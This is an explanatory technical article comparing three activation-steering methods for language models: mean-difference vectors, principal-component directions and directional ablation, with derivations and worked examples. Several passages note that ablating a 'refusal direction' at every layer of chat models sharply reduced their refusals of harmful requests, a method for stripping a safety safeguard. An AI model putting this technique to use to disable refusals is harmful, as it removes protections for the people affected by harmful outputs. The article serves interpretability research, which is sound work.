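# Mean-difference vectors, principal-component directions and directional ablation: how three activation-steering methods work and compare

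## What the three methods are and how they fit together

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same, and the rest of the computation continues from the edited values. Researchers have used the technique to increase or reduce how much chat models flatter users, to keep a model writing about weddings, and to find out what inside a chat model makes it refuse a request.

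Comparisons of steering methods often include mean difference, principal component analysis (PCA) and directional ablation. The comparison is awkward because mean difference and PCA are ways of finding a direction inside the model that corresponds to a concept, whereas directional ablation is a way of using a direction after finding it.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward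 network, processes each position separately.

Neither component overwrites the vector that it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. With hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector at token position i on entry to layer l, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the two steps in this form:

h̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(h₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(h̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

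The equations leave out some details, such as the normalisation inside each layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the term "residual stream".

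Each layer adds its output to h, so h at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 13, it becomes part of this sum just as a layer's output does, and all later layers compute with it. But if an experimenter removes something at layer 13 only, layer 14 may add it back, so Arditi and colleagues repeat the removal at every layer.

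### Concepts as directions

A direction in this space is a vector r̂ of length one, with as many entries as h. The dot product r̂ᵀh is a single number, the component of h along r̂. A model represents a concept as a direction if, for some r̂, this number tracks the concept, for instance by being large when the text is about weddings and small when it is not.

The general form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) state it informally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. The hypothesis has roots in older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same gender vector separated both pairs. But how well this pattern held depended on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues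 (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogy puzzles and under 30% on a larger one.

The hypothesis has a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false, because language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, and several models represent the numbers in addition problems on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not linear. For the same reason, it gives no assurance that the next concept somebody wants to steer is a linear direction.

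Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Research on a model trained on records of the board game Othello shows that the choice of feature can greatly affect the result. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell black stones from white ones, and got only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones. So a failed search for a direction may only mean that the experimenter has described the concept in the wrong terms. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations count as the same.

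The most useful distinction for steering in the survey by Lee and colleagues is between forming a representation and using it. A concept may be readable from the activations even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Mean difference and PCA both work from recorded activations, so by themselves they can show at most that the concept is readable. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention, either adding the direction or removing it.

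The mathematical results of Park and colleagues concern the last layer, just before the model computes its output scores, but experimenters tend to find that steering works best around the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. Anyone who steers at a middle layer is therefore assuming that the results also hold there, which needs to be tested for each concept and model.

### Origins and data

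The three methods took their current form in 2023 and 2024. Subramani and colleagues had already steered models in 2022, but they searched for each vector by gradient descent. In 2023, Turner and colleagues used subtraction instead. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations, scaled it, and added it while the model continued some other text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which usually takes the top principal component of differences between activations. They also listed several ways to apply a direction, including projecting it out, which they trace to earlier work on probes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one, averaged the differences to reduce noise,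 and called the method CAA. (Some later papers cite this work as "Rimsky et al.", after the first author's earlier surname.) In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for refusal in 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it sharply reduced their refusals of harmful ones.

All of these methods start from contrastive data, which contains examples that show a concept and examples that do not. Ideally, the examples come in contrastive pairs, two inputs that are as alike as possible apart from the concept, so that subtracting their activations cancels whatever they have in common. Panickssery and colleagues come close to this ideal with pairs that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite.

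Even with this tight design, when Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, the points always separated by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. If the wanted answer had always been A, the average difference would have mixed the behaviour with the letter. They therefore looked for a second separation, by behaviour, which emerged about a third of the way through the layers.

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from several collections of test prompts and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two sets were not paired. The mean-difference method does not need pairs because it averages each set separately, so any other systematic difference between the sets, such as one in length or phrasing, also goes into the vector.

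Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels. For a concept such as truthfulness, they place each example in a template that asks the model to consider how much of the concept the example contains, then apply PCA to differences between the resulting activations. Unlike a mean difference, PCA doesn't require anyone to label which examples are truthful. In practice, they still use a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "more truthful".

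### Two separate choices

Steering requires choosing how to find a direction and how to apply it. Zou and colleagues explicitly separate these choices. They call the vector a "controller" and list the operations that use it separately. The simplest is addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount. Projection, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation, sets each activation's component along the direction to zero. Two ways of finding a direction and two ways of applying it give four combinations, and the literature has an example of each.

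| | Add the direction | Project the direction out |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean difference** | Panickssery and colleagues add a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 Chat, at the tokens after the user's prompt | Arditi and colleagues ablate a refusal direction at every layer of 13 chat models |
| **Principal component** | Zou and colleagues add an honesty vector to make a model's statements more honest | Zou and colleagues remove a utility direction from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model |

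The experiment in the bottom right cell tested how well a model judges which of two scenarios has more "utility", meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. Zou and colleagues projected the direction out and measured how far the model's accuracy fell, much as a neurologist studies a brain region through the effects of damage to it. In the same study, they ran this test on a mean-difference direction and also used both directions additively to push the model's continuations of a story towards pleasant or unpleasant events.

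Mathematically, then, any way of finding a direction can be combined with any way of applying it. Mean difference and PCA are ways of finding a direction, while ablation is a way of applying one, so "does ablation work better than PCA?" can't be answered without specifying which direction to ablate and what to do with the principal component. A better comparison either fixes the intervention and tests which direction works best with it, or fixes the direction and tests how adding it differs from removing it. Im and Li (2025) take the first approach in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They always add the vector, at the same layer of the same model, and vary only how they compute it.

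The choice of how to find a direction and the choice of how to apply it interact in one respect. Length and sign matter when a vector is added, since a vector that is too short does almost nothing and one with the wrong sign pushes the model away from the concept. Neither matters for ablation, because r̂ and −r̂ lie on the same line and projecting out either removes the same component. The data determine the length and sign of a mean-difference vector, but a principal component has length one by definition and an arbitrary sign. An experimenter must therefore choose a length and a sign to add a principal component, but not to ablate it.

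### What the names refer to

Much of the confusion comes from abbreviations that cover both choices at once. The main example is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. Its software has separate modules for generating, selecting and applying a direction, but its results appear under five short names, each of which stands for a complete combination of the three steps.

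| Name in SteeringSafety | How the direction is found | How it is applied | At which tokens | At which layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Mean difference | Directional ablation | All | All |
| ACE | Mean difference | Affine ablation, to a reference level instead of zero | All | One |
| CAA | Mean difference, from A/B questions | Addition | After the instruction | One |
| PCA | Top principal component of contrastive activations | Addition | All | One |
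| LAT | Top principal component of differences between randomly paired activations | Addition | All | Cumulatively, up to the selected layer |

"DIM" is the name most likely to mislead. It is short for "difference-in-means", which Arditi and colleagues use for the estimator alone, however the vector is then applied. In the SteeringSafety benchmark, "DIM" means a mean-difference direction applied by ablation, and "CAA" means a mean-difference direction applied by addition. Both use the same estimator, which is easy to miss because only DIM is named after it. The benchmark's use of "CAA" matches the original usage and the definition in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), the paper from which it takes ACE. The benchmark uses "PCA" to mean a principal component applied by addition, although PCA itself doesn't imply any intervention.

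Other papers divide the methods differently. For Zou and colleagues, a LAT scan ends once it has produced a direction, and their experiments include variants that use a mean difference instead of PCA. In SteeringSafety, LAT also includes a particular way of adding that direction. Im and Li use "RepE" (representation engineering) for the top principal component of paired differences, whereas Zou and colleagues used the phrase for a whole research area that included mean differences and even a form of fine-tuning.

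These conventions make it hard to explain a gap in scores between two recipes in SteeringSafety, because no two of the five recipes differ in only one choice. If DIM scores higher than PCA on some behaviour, the gap could come from the estimator (mean difference or principal component), the operation (ablation or addition) or the number of layers (every layer or one). CAA and PCA both use addition at a single layer, but they differ in the estimator, the format of the contrastive data and the tokens they modify. DIM and ACE share the estimator and the tokens, but differ in the operation and the layers. Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim to explain why a recipe behaves as it does, and a comparison of these recipes could hardly support such an explanation.

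## Computing a mean-difference vector

Three of the five methods in the SteeringSafety benchmark start by computing a mean difference. Choosing the examples is harder than the calculation, which needs no training and only subtracts the average recorded activation for one set of examples from the average for another.

### From examples to a vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computes vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. One of them is myopia, a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. A question in the myopia dataset offers the model 10 dollars immediately or 100 dollars after a week. The experimenter writes the question out twice, ending once with the letter of the myopic answer and once with the letter of the patient one, and runs the model on both versions. At the position of the answer letter, the experimenter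 records the residual stream after a chosen layer, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the patient activation from the myopic one gives a difference for this pair, δᵢ = h₊,ᵢ − h₋,ᵢ. The mean-difference vector μ is the average over N such pairs:

μ = (1/N) Σᵢ (h₊,ᵢ − h₋,ᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ h₊,ᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ h₋,ᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋

The middle step splits one sum into two, so the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the class means μ₊ and μ₋. Shuffling the negative examples among the pairs would therefore leave μ unchanged, so pairing helps only by putting the same questions into both classes.

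The experimenter must also choose a layer. Im and Li tried several and chose layer 13 of the same Llama model, which Braun also uses. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, use a method that takes less compute because it doesn't rerun the model for each candidate. They compute a candidate vector u at every layer and use the model's gradients to estimate how much adding it would change the next-token probabilities. The estimate is uᵀ(∂L/∂h), where L measures the change in the output. They then take the layer with the largest estimated effect, ignoring early layers, where the candidates mostly reflect particular tokens. They chose layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter model and layers 24 and 29 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

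A few hundred pairs are usually enough. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and measured its cosine similarity to vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For most behaviours, the similarity reached 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the reference vector was computed from the same pairs as the subsets.

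### What the length of the vector means

The length of μ is the distance between the two class means, so adding μ with a steering coefficient of 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one.

The length also depends on how well the pairs agree. Suppose that two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), which is almost as long as each of them. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, each is as long as before, but the mean is only (1, 0), because the larger components cancel. In general,

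(1/N) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≥ ‖μ‖,

with equality only when all the differences point the same way. Braun divided the left side by the right and got about 2 for the behaviours that responded best to steering and more than 4 for those that responded worst. If all differences in a set are equally long, a ratio of 2 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.5 between the differences and μ, or an angle of about 60 degrees. A ratio of 4 corresponds to about 75 degrees. Even a good mean-difference vector thus points well away from most of the differences behind it. But 500 differences with no common direction would give a ratio of about 22, the square root of 500, so the worst vectors in the study still reflected some agreement.

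### Other ways to choose the two sets

An answer-letter pair gives the model's activations after it has processed an answer. The alternative is to record activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates an answer. Both prompts then contain the same question, preceded by an instruction or worked examples that encourage the behaviour in one prompt and discourage it in the other.

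Braun compared seven prompt designs that combined these elements differently. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. Braun attributes this to the different computations required to choose an answer letter and to produce the token after it. No design steered clearly better than the rest, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one design was generally hard to steer with the others. Braun tested every vector in the same format, which resembles the prompts used to produce the answer-letter vectors, so the comparison may slightly favour them.

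Some behaviours have no natural opposite. Venhoff and colleagues studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and wanted a vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. It is hard to write two chains that are identical except for the backtracking. Instead, they generated 500 chains, used GPT-4o to label the passages that showed each behaviour, and averaged the activations over those passages and the token just before each one. They then subtracted the mean over the full dataset from this average. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it.

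Using the overall mean changes less than one might expect. If a share p of the recorded activations shows the behaviour, the overall mean is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and subtracting it gives

μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The vector points in the same direction as the ordinary mean difference but is shorter. Venhoff and colleagues then rescale every vector to the length of the average activation at its layer. This makes the strengths of different behaviours comparable but discards the information about agreement in the original length.

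### Mean-centring, and "love minus hate"

Subtracting a mean is necessary because activations at any given layer share a large common component, which shifts them away from zero. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ojorgensen (2023) calls this component the centre. ojorgensen averaged the activations of GPT-2-XL over 200 short fantasy stories, did the same for science fiction and for sports, and looked up which tokens each average most strongly promoted. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the centre, a step known as mean-centring, the fantasy list included "Elven" and "magical", and the science-fiction list included "interstellar" and "asteroids".

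Subtracting one class mean from another removes the centre, since both means contain it, but can bring in a second concept. In ojorgensen's notation, the activation for "Love" is love + centre and the activation for "Hate" is hate + centre, so the vector that Turner and colleagues used is love − hate. If love and hate are opposite ends of one direction, this is a longer love vector. But if they are separate directions, adding the vector pushes the model both towards love and away from hate, and either effect could explain a change in the text. Subtracting the centre from each activation gives two vectors, which an experimenter can test one at a time. ojorgensen supported this account with individual examples of steered text but had not yet run a systematic experiment.

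### In what sense the mean is optimal

Im and Li prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the mean difference is the best vector to add, for a specific meaning of "best". Suppose that an experimenter adds the same vector v to every negative activation and wants each result to land as close as possible to the matching positive activation. The error is the mean squared distance E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², where E denotes the average over pairs. With δ = h₊ − h₋ and μ = E[δ], writing δ − v as (δ − μ) + (μ − v) and expanding the square gives

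E‖δ − v‖² = E‖δ − μ‖² + 2(μ − v)ᵀE[δ − μ] + ‖μ − v‖².

The average of δ − μ is zero, so the middle term vanishes:

E‖δ − v‖² = E‖δ − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖².

The first term does not depend on v. The second is zero if v = μ and positive otherwise, so the mean difference is the unique minimizer. The proof holds if the differences have finite variance, as they do in any finite set of recorded activations.

Setting v = 0 in the last equation shows that the best shift, μ, removes ‖μ‖² from an initial error of E‖δ‖². Based on Braun's length ratios, this is at most about a quarter of the initial error for the most steerable behaviours and less than a sixteenth for the least steerable. Most of the distance between a negative activation and its positive partner therefore remains, whichever constant vector is added.

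Steering can still work well for the first group, which suggests that squared distance is a poor measure of success. It weights all 4,096 dimensions equally, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Im and Li also use validation data to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, which would be unnecessary if the multiplier that best reconstructs the activations, 1, always gave the best behaviour.

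The theorem also measures error only on negative examples. In practice, the vector shifts activations on every input, including those where the model would have shown the behaviour anyway, and Im and Li found that steering often made these cases worse. Because the theorem compares only constant shifts, it is no reason to prefer a mean difference to any other direction when projecting a direction out.

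### Belrose's worst-case argument

Nora Belrose made a different case for the mean difference in 2023, on the blog of the research group EleutherAI. Her argument allows for experimenter's labels that are noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Suppose the model extracts its own version of the concept from an activation h through a linear function η(h) = βᵀh + c, with β unknown. Belrose assumes that η predicts the experimenter's labels better than any constant guess. She measures prediction with a convex loss that never increases when the score rises on a positive example or falls on a negative one. Most standard classification losses meet this condition.

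It follows that βᵀμ > 0, so adding μ always raises η. If βᵀμ were zero or negative, the average η would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average would not increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not increase it either, since this would not lower the scores of positive examples or raise those of negative ones. The result would be a constant guess at least as good as η, which contradicts the assumption.

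Belrose then asks which unit vector u is the safest to add when β is unknown. Adding u changes η by uᵀβ. If u has any component perpendicular to μ, β can satisfy the assumption and still have an arbitrarily large component in the opposite direction, which makes uᵀβ arbitrarily negative. Only the direction of μ rules this out, so it has the best worst case. If β were known, adding β itself would be better.

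The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size. β may be almost at right angles to μ, and steering then has hardly any effect. The guarantee also depends on the model using the concept linearly at that layer. The argument is about adding a vector, but a later post from EleutherAI derives a similar result for erasing a concept.

The inequality βᵀμ > 0 also holds for every unintended linear feature that predicts the labels better than a constant guess. If the positive examples are more formal than the negative ones, and formality can be read linearly from the activations, then adding μ also increases the formality readout.

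### Confounds and outliers

The sports vector in ojorgensen's post had such a confound. After mean-centring, its top tokens included "swirling", "clenched" and "longing", which suit dramatic fiction better than sport. All the positive examples were stories, so the vector contained whatever stories have in common. When ojorgensen instead subtracted the average over stories of various genres, the top tokens included "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley". Adding more sports stories would not have solved the problem, because averaging reduces only what varies between examples.

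The mean difference is also sensitive to outliers. In a set of 100 pairs, a single difference 99 times as long as each of the others can influence μ as much as all the others together. Im and Li mention outliers as one reason the mean difference may not suit every example. Outliers do not seem to explain the failures in Braun's data, where the lengths of the differences followed roughly bell-shaped curves, with a similar relative spread for easy and hard behaviours.

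### Why some vectors are unreliable

In Braun's study, the direction of the differences distinguished the behaviours that were easy to steer from those that were hard. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun computed a vector from 250 answer-letter pairs, added it at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1, and tested it on 500 new questions. Braun measured the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour as that answer's score before the softmax minus the other answer's score. Steering raised this preference on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

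Two properties of the training activations predicted these results. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and μ. The second is how well the two classes separate along the line through their means. After projecting every activation onto this line, Braun computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values in the two classes and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Behaviours with high agreement or high d′ showed larger effects and fewer reversals. For the most steerable behaviours, the two classes formed tight groups with a gap between them, while for the least steerable they overlapped heavily.

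Braun also projected the activations onto directions learned by two kinds of linear classifier. Along these directions, the classes hardly overlapped even for hard behaviours. This is weak evidence that the concept is readable along some direction other than μ, because the classifiers had trained on the same points, and a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

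Braun concludes that a single constant shift is too simple for some behaviours, a view that also motivates methods that use several vectors for one concept. High agreement between differences does not guarantee good steering. Prompts with instructions produced differences that agreed much more closely, so for most behaviours 10 pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but the vectors steered no better. Some of that agreement may come from the wording of the instructions rather than the behaviour. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt design than for choosing between designs.

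All of this comes from one model, released in 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations around their own means. The ratio has a simple link to Im and Li's theorem. If positive and negative examples are paired at random, the denominator is the expected error that remains after the best constant shift, and the numerator is the error that the shift removes.

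Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the rate at which the model's preference rises with the steering coefficient. Steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the signal-to-noise ratio across all models, and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. It correlated almost as strongly with directional agreement. After they controlled for differences between datasets, the correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. An experimenter could therefore use the ratio to rule out unpromising behaviours or layers before steering.

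To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction plus a random mixture of other features. The ratio closely tracked how well μ recovered the known direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and was only weakly related to the number of other features active at once. Steering may therefore fail because μ is a poor estimate of a direction that exists. Braun suspects instead that for some behaviours no single direction is adequate. We can't use the artificial data to tell which explanation is right, because they were built to contain a true direction. In Braun's subset experiment, most vectors barely changed beyond 150 pairs, so if they were poor estimates, the cause was more likely a systematic difference between the classes than too few examples.

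Both studies report correlations and measure steering on multiple-choice questions, not free text. It is also unclear whether the predictors matter for ablation. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the findings to apply to other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure about methods that use projections.

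## Computing a principal-component direction

PCA takes an unlabelled set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. That direction is useful for steering only if the concept is the largest source of variation, which depends on the vectors the experimenter supplies. Papers and toolkits apply PCA to several kinds of vectors, and on the same data, one kind can give the concept's direction while another gives a direction at right angles to it.

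### How PCA works

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors, x̄ their mean, and u a vector of length one. The component of xᵢ along u is uᵀxᵢ, and the variance of these components is

(1/n) Σᵢ (uᵀxᵢ − uᵀx̄)² = uᵀCu, where C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

The first principal component is the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀCu, the variance along u, where C is the covariance matrix. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint uᵀu = 1 gives Cu = λu. So u is an eigenvector of C, a vector that C rescales without turning, and λ is the variance along it. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest λ. For example, if two coordinates vary independently with variances 9 and 1, the first principal component is the first coordinate axis.

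Without the constraint on length, uᵀCu would have no maximum, because doubling u multiplies it by four. Replacing u with −u leaves uᵀCu unchanged. The length and sign of a principal component therefore contain no information about the data.

Subtracting x̄ is known as centring. Without it, PCA maximises uᵀMu instead, where M is the second-moment matrix:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ = C + x̄x̄ᵀ.

For raw activations, the mean x̄ is mostly the large component that all activations at a layer share, so PCA without centring returns roughly that component. For differences between positive and negative activations, the shared component has already cancelled and x̄ is the mean difference, so centring removes what the experimenter is looking for.

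### Which vectors go into PCA

Two open-source toolkits, EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) and the library described in *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), give explicit formulas for their recipes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies PCA in a study of the characters that chat models can play. The table sets these recipes beside those from papers introduced earlier.

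| Vectors that go into PCA | Where the recipe appears |
|---|---|
| Activations from one class only | Lu and colleagues, with one average per character |
| Activations from both classes, pooled | Siu and colleagues ("PCA"); Im and Li ("Top PC") |
| Both activations of each contrastive pair, minus the pair's midpoint | Xu and colleagues ("Center PCA") |
| Positive minus negative activation in each pair | Im and Li ("RepE"); Xu and colleagues ("Diff PCA"); Siddique and colleagues (the default) |
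| The same differences, with alternating signs | Zou and colleagues (LAT, for functions) |
| Differences between activations paired at random | Zou and colleagues (LAT, for concepts); Siu and colleagues ("LAT") |

LAT appears twice because Zou and colleagues form pairs in two ways. For a concept, they place each example in a template, as described earlier, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair the examples without using labels, usually into 5 to 128 pairs, and normalise the difference between the two activations in each pair before applying PCA. They note that pairs that contrast strongly in the concept tend to give more consistent directions, but that random pairs often work well enough. In a balanced set, about half of the random pairs contain two examples of the same class.

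Zou and colleagues use the term "function" for a process such as being honest. For a function, they pair activations from the same statement rather than at random. The model processes the statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They then subtract the two activations at each token of the statement and reverse the sign of every other difference, which gives (−1)ⁱ(h₊,ᵢ − h₋,ᵢ).

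Later descriptions of LAT vary, so the name alone isn't enough to identify the calculation used. Siddique and colleagues present their PCA option as building on LAT, but they use labelled pairs and always subtract the negative activation from the positive one. *L2V-CoT* (2025), a paper on the cross-modal transfer of step-by-step reasoning, describes LAT as using a positive and a negative version of each prompt and taking a mean at the end, which is closer to a mean difference than to PCA.

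### One class, or both classes pooled

With positive examples alone, the covariance matrix is Σ₊, which measures the spread of the positive activations around their own mean and does not depend on the mean difference μ. Shifting all the positive activations away from the negative ones by the same vector would therefore leave the first principal component unchanged. This method can find a concept only if the positive examples show it to different degrees.

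Pooling the two classes brings μ in. Place the origin midway between the class means, so that the positive activations have mean μ/2 and the negative ones −μ/2. If the classes are equally large, the overall mean is zero, and the covariance matrix is the average of the two second-moment matrices:

½(Σ₊ + ¼μμᵀ) + ½(Σ₋ + ¼μμᵀ) = Σ_within + ¼μμᵀ,

where Σ_within is the average of Σ₊ and Σ₋. The variance along a unit vector u is then uᵀΣ_within u + ¼(uᵀμ)². Everything else that varies within the classes, such as topic, length and phrasing, contributes to the first term and competes with the concept in the second.

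Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, with within-class variances 9 and 1, and that the class means differ by μ = (0, 4). The concept adds ¼ × 16 = 4 to the variance of the second coordinate, so the total variances are 9 and 5. The first principal component is therefore the first axis, which is perpendicular to the concept direction. If the class means are twice as far apart, with μ = (0, 8), the concept adds 16, the totals are 9 and 17, and PCA correctly returns the second axis. PCA switches to the second axis when the distance between the class means exceeds √32, or about 5.7.

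PCA fails in the first case even though the classes are easy to tell apart. Their means are four standard deviations apart along the second axis, so d′, the measure of separation that Braun used, is 4. If both classes follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies only about 2% of examples. For PCA to work, μ must be long compared with the spread along the noisiest direction, whereas classification usually requires only that μ be long compared with the spread along μ itself.

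In this example, the first principal component is either parallel or perpendicular to μ because μ lies along one of the axes. More often it points somewhere in between. With the same within-class variances and μ = (3, 4), it points about 31 degrees away from μ, towards the noisy axis. PCA always recovers the direction of μ only if the within-class variance is the same in every direction.

Unequal classes make the problem worse. If a share p of the examples is positive, the factor ¼ becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1. Siu and colleagues cut the larger class to the size of the smaller one before applying PCA, which keeps the factor at ¼.

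Im and Li give a real example in their plots of activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The two classes separated along the mean difference, but the direction in which they differed was nearly perpendicular to both PCA directions.

### Pairs, and what centring removes

As before, let δ = h₊ − h₋ be the difference within a contrastive pair and μ its mean. If Σ_δ is the covariance matrix of the differences, the formula for M gives their second-moment matrix as

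E[δδᵀ] = Σ_δ + μμᵀ.

PCA without centring finds the top eigenvector of Σ_δ + μμᵀ, where μμᵀ now has a weight of 1 instead of ¼. PCA with centring uses Σ_δ alone, which removes the concept and leaves only the variation between pairs. For example, if the differences have mean (0, 4) and variances 9 and 1, the uncentred totals are 9 and 17, so PCA returns the second axis, which is the concept direction. The centred totals are 9 and 1, so PCA wrongly returns the first axis.

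Siddique and colleagues' formula gives the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖², where the rows of X are the uncentred differences. Xu and colleagues' formula for "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences but does not specify whether to centre them. Standard PCA software usually subtracts the mean automatically, so a programmer who passes labelled differences to it gets the centred version, perhaps without noticing.

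Two of the recipes avoid this danger. If the signs of the differences alternate, their mean is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. Flipping the signs does not change the second-moment matrix, because (−δ)(−δ)ᵀ = δδᵀ. This is a practical reason for the factor (−1)ⁱ in Zou and colleagues' formula for functions.

Centring each pair on its midpoint has the same effect. The midpoint is m = ½(h₊ + h₋), so h₊ − m = δ/2 and h₋ − m = −δ/2. Every pair contributes two opposite vectors, and the overall mean is exactly zero. The covariance matrix is

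½E[(δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ] + ½E[(−δ/2)(−δ/2)ᵀ] = ¼(Σ_δ + μμᵀ).

Multiplying a matrix by ¼ does not change its eigenvectors, so "Center PCA" gives the same direction as PCA of uncentred differences. Both this recipe and the alternating one require knowing which member of a pair is positive only when choosing the sign at the end.

Random pairs behave differently. If a and b are two independent draws from the pooled activations, the covariance matrix of their difference is twice that of a single draw:

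E[(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ] = 2(Σ_within + ¼μμᵀ) = 2Σ_within + ½μμᵀ.

LAT with random pairs therefore estimates the same direction as PCA of the pooled activations, apart from sampling noise and the normalisation of each difference. Subtraction does not help here, because the two members of a pair share only the template. Normalising has some effect, because it prevents a few very long differences from dominating.

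The next table applies these formulas to activations with within-class variances 9 and 1 and μ = (0, 4). For the matched pairs, matching is assumed to halve the variance of the differences. The LAT row leaves out the normalisation.

| Recipe | First axis | Second axis (the concept) | What PCA returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples only | 9 | 1 | The wrong axis |
| Both classes pooled | 9 | 5 | The wrong axis |
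| Random pairs without labels (LAT for concepts) | 18 | 10 | The wrong axis |
| Random positive–negative pairs, uncentred | 18 | 18 | A tie |
| Matched pairs, uncentred or with alternating signs | 9 | 17 | The concept |
| Matched pairs, minus their midpoints | 2.25 | 4.25 | The concept |
| Matched pairs, centred | 9 | 1 | The wrong axis |

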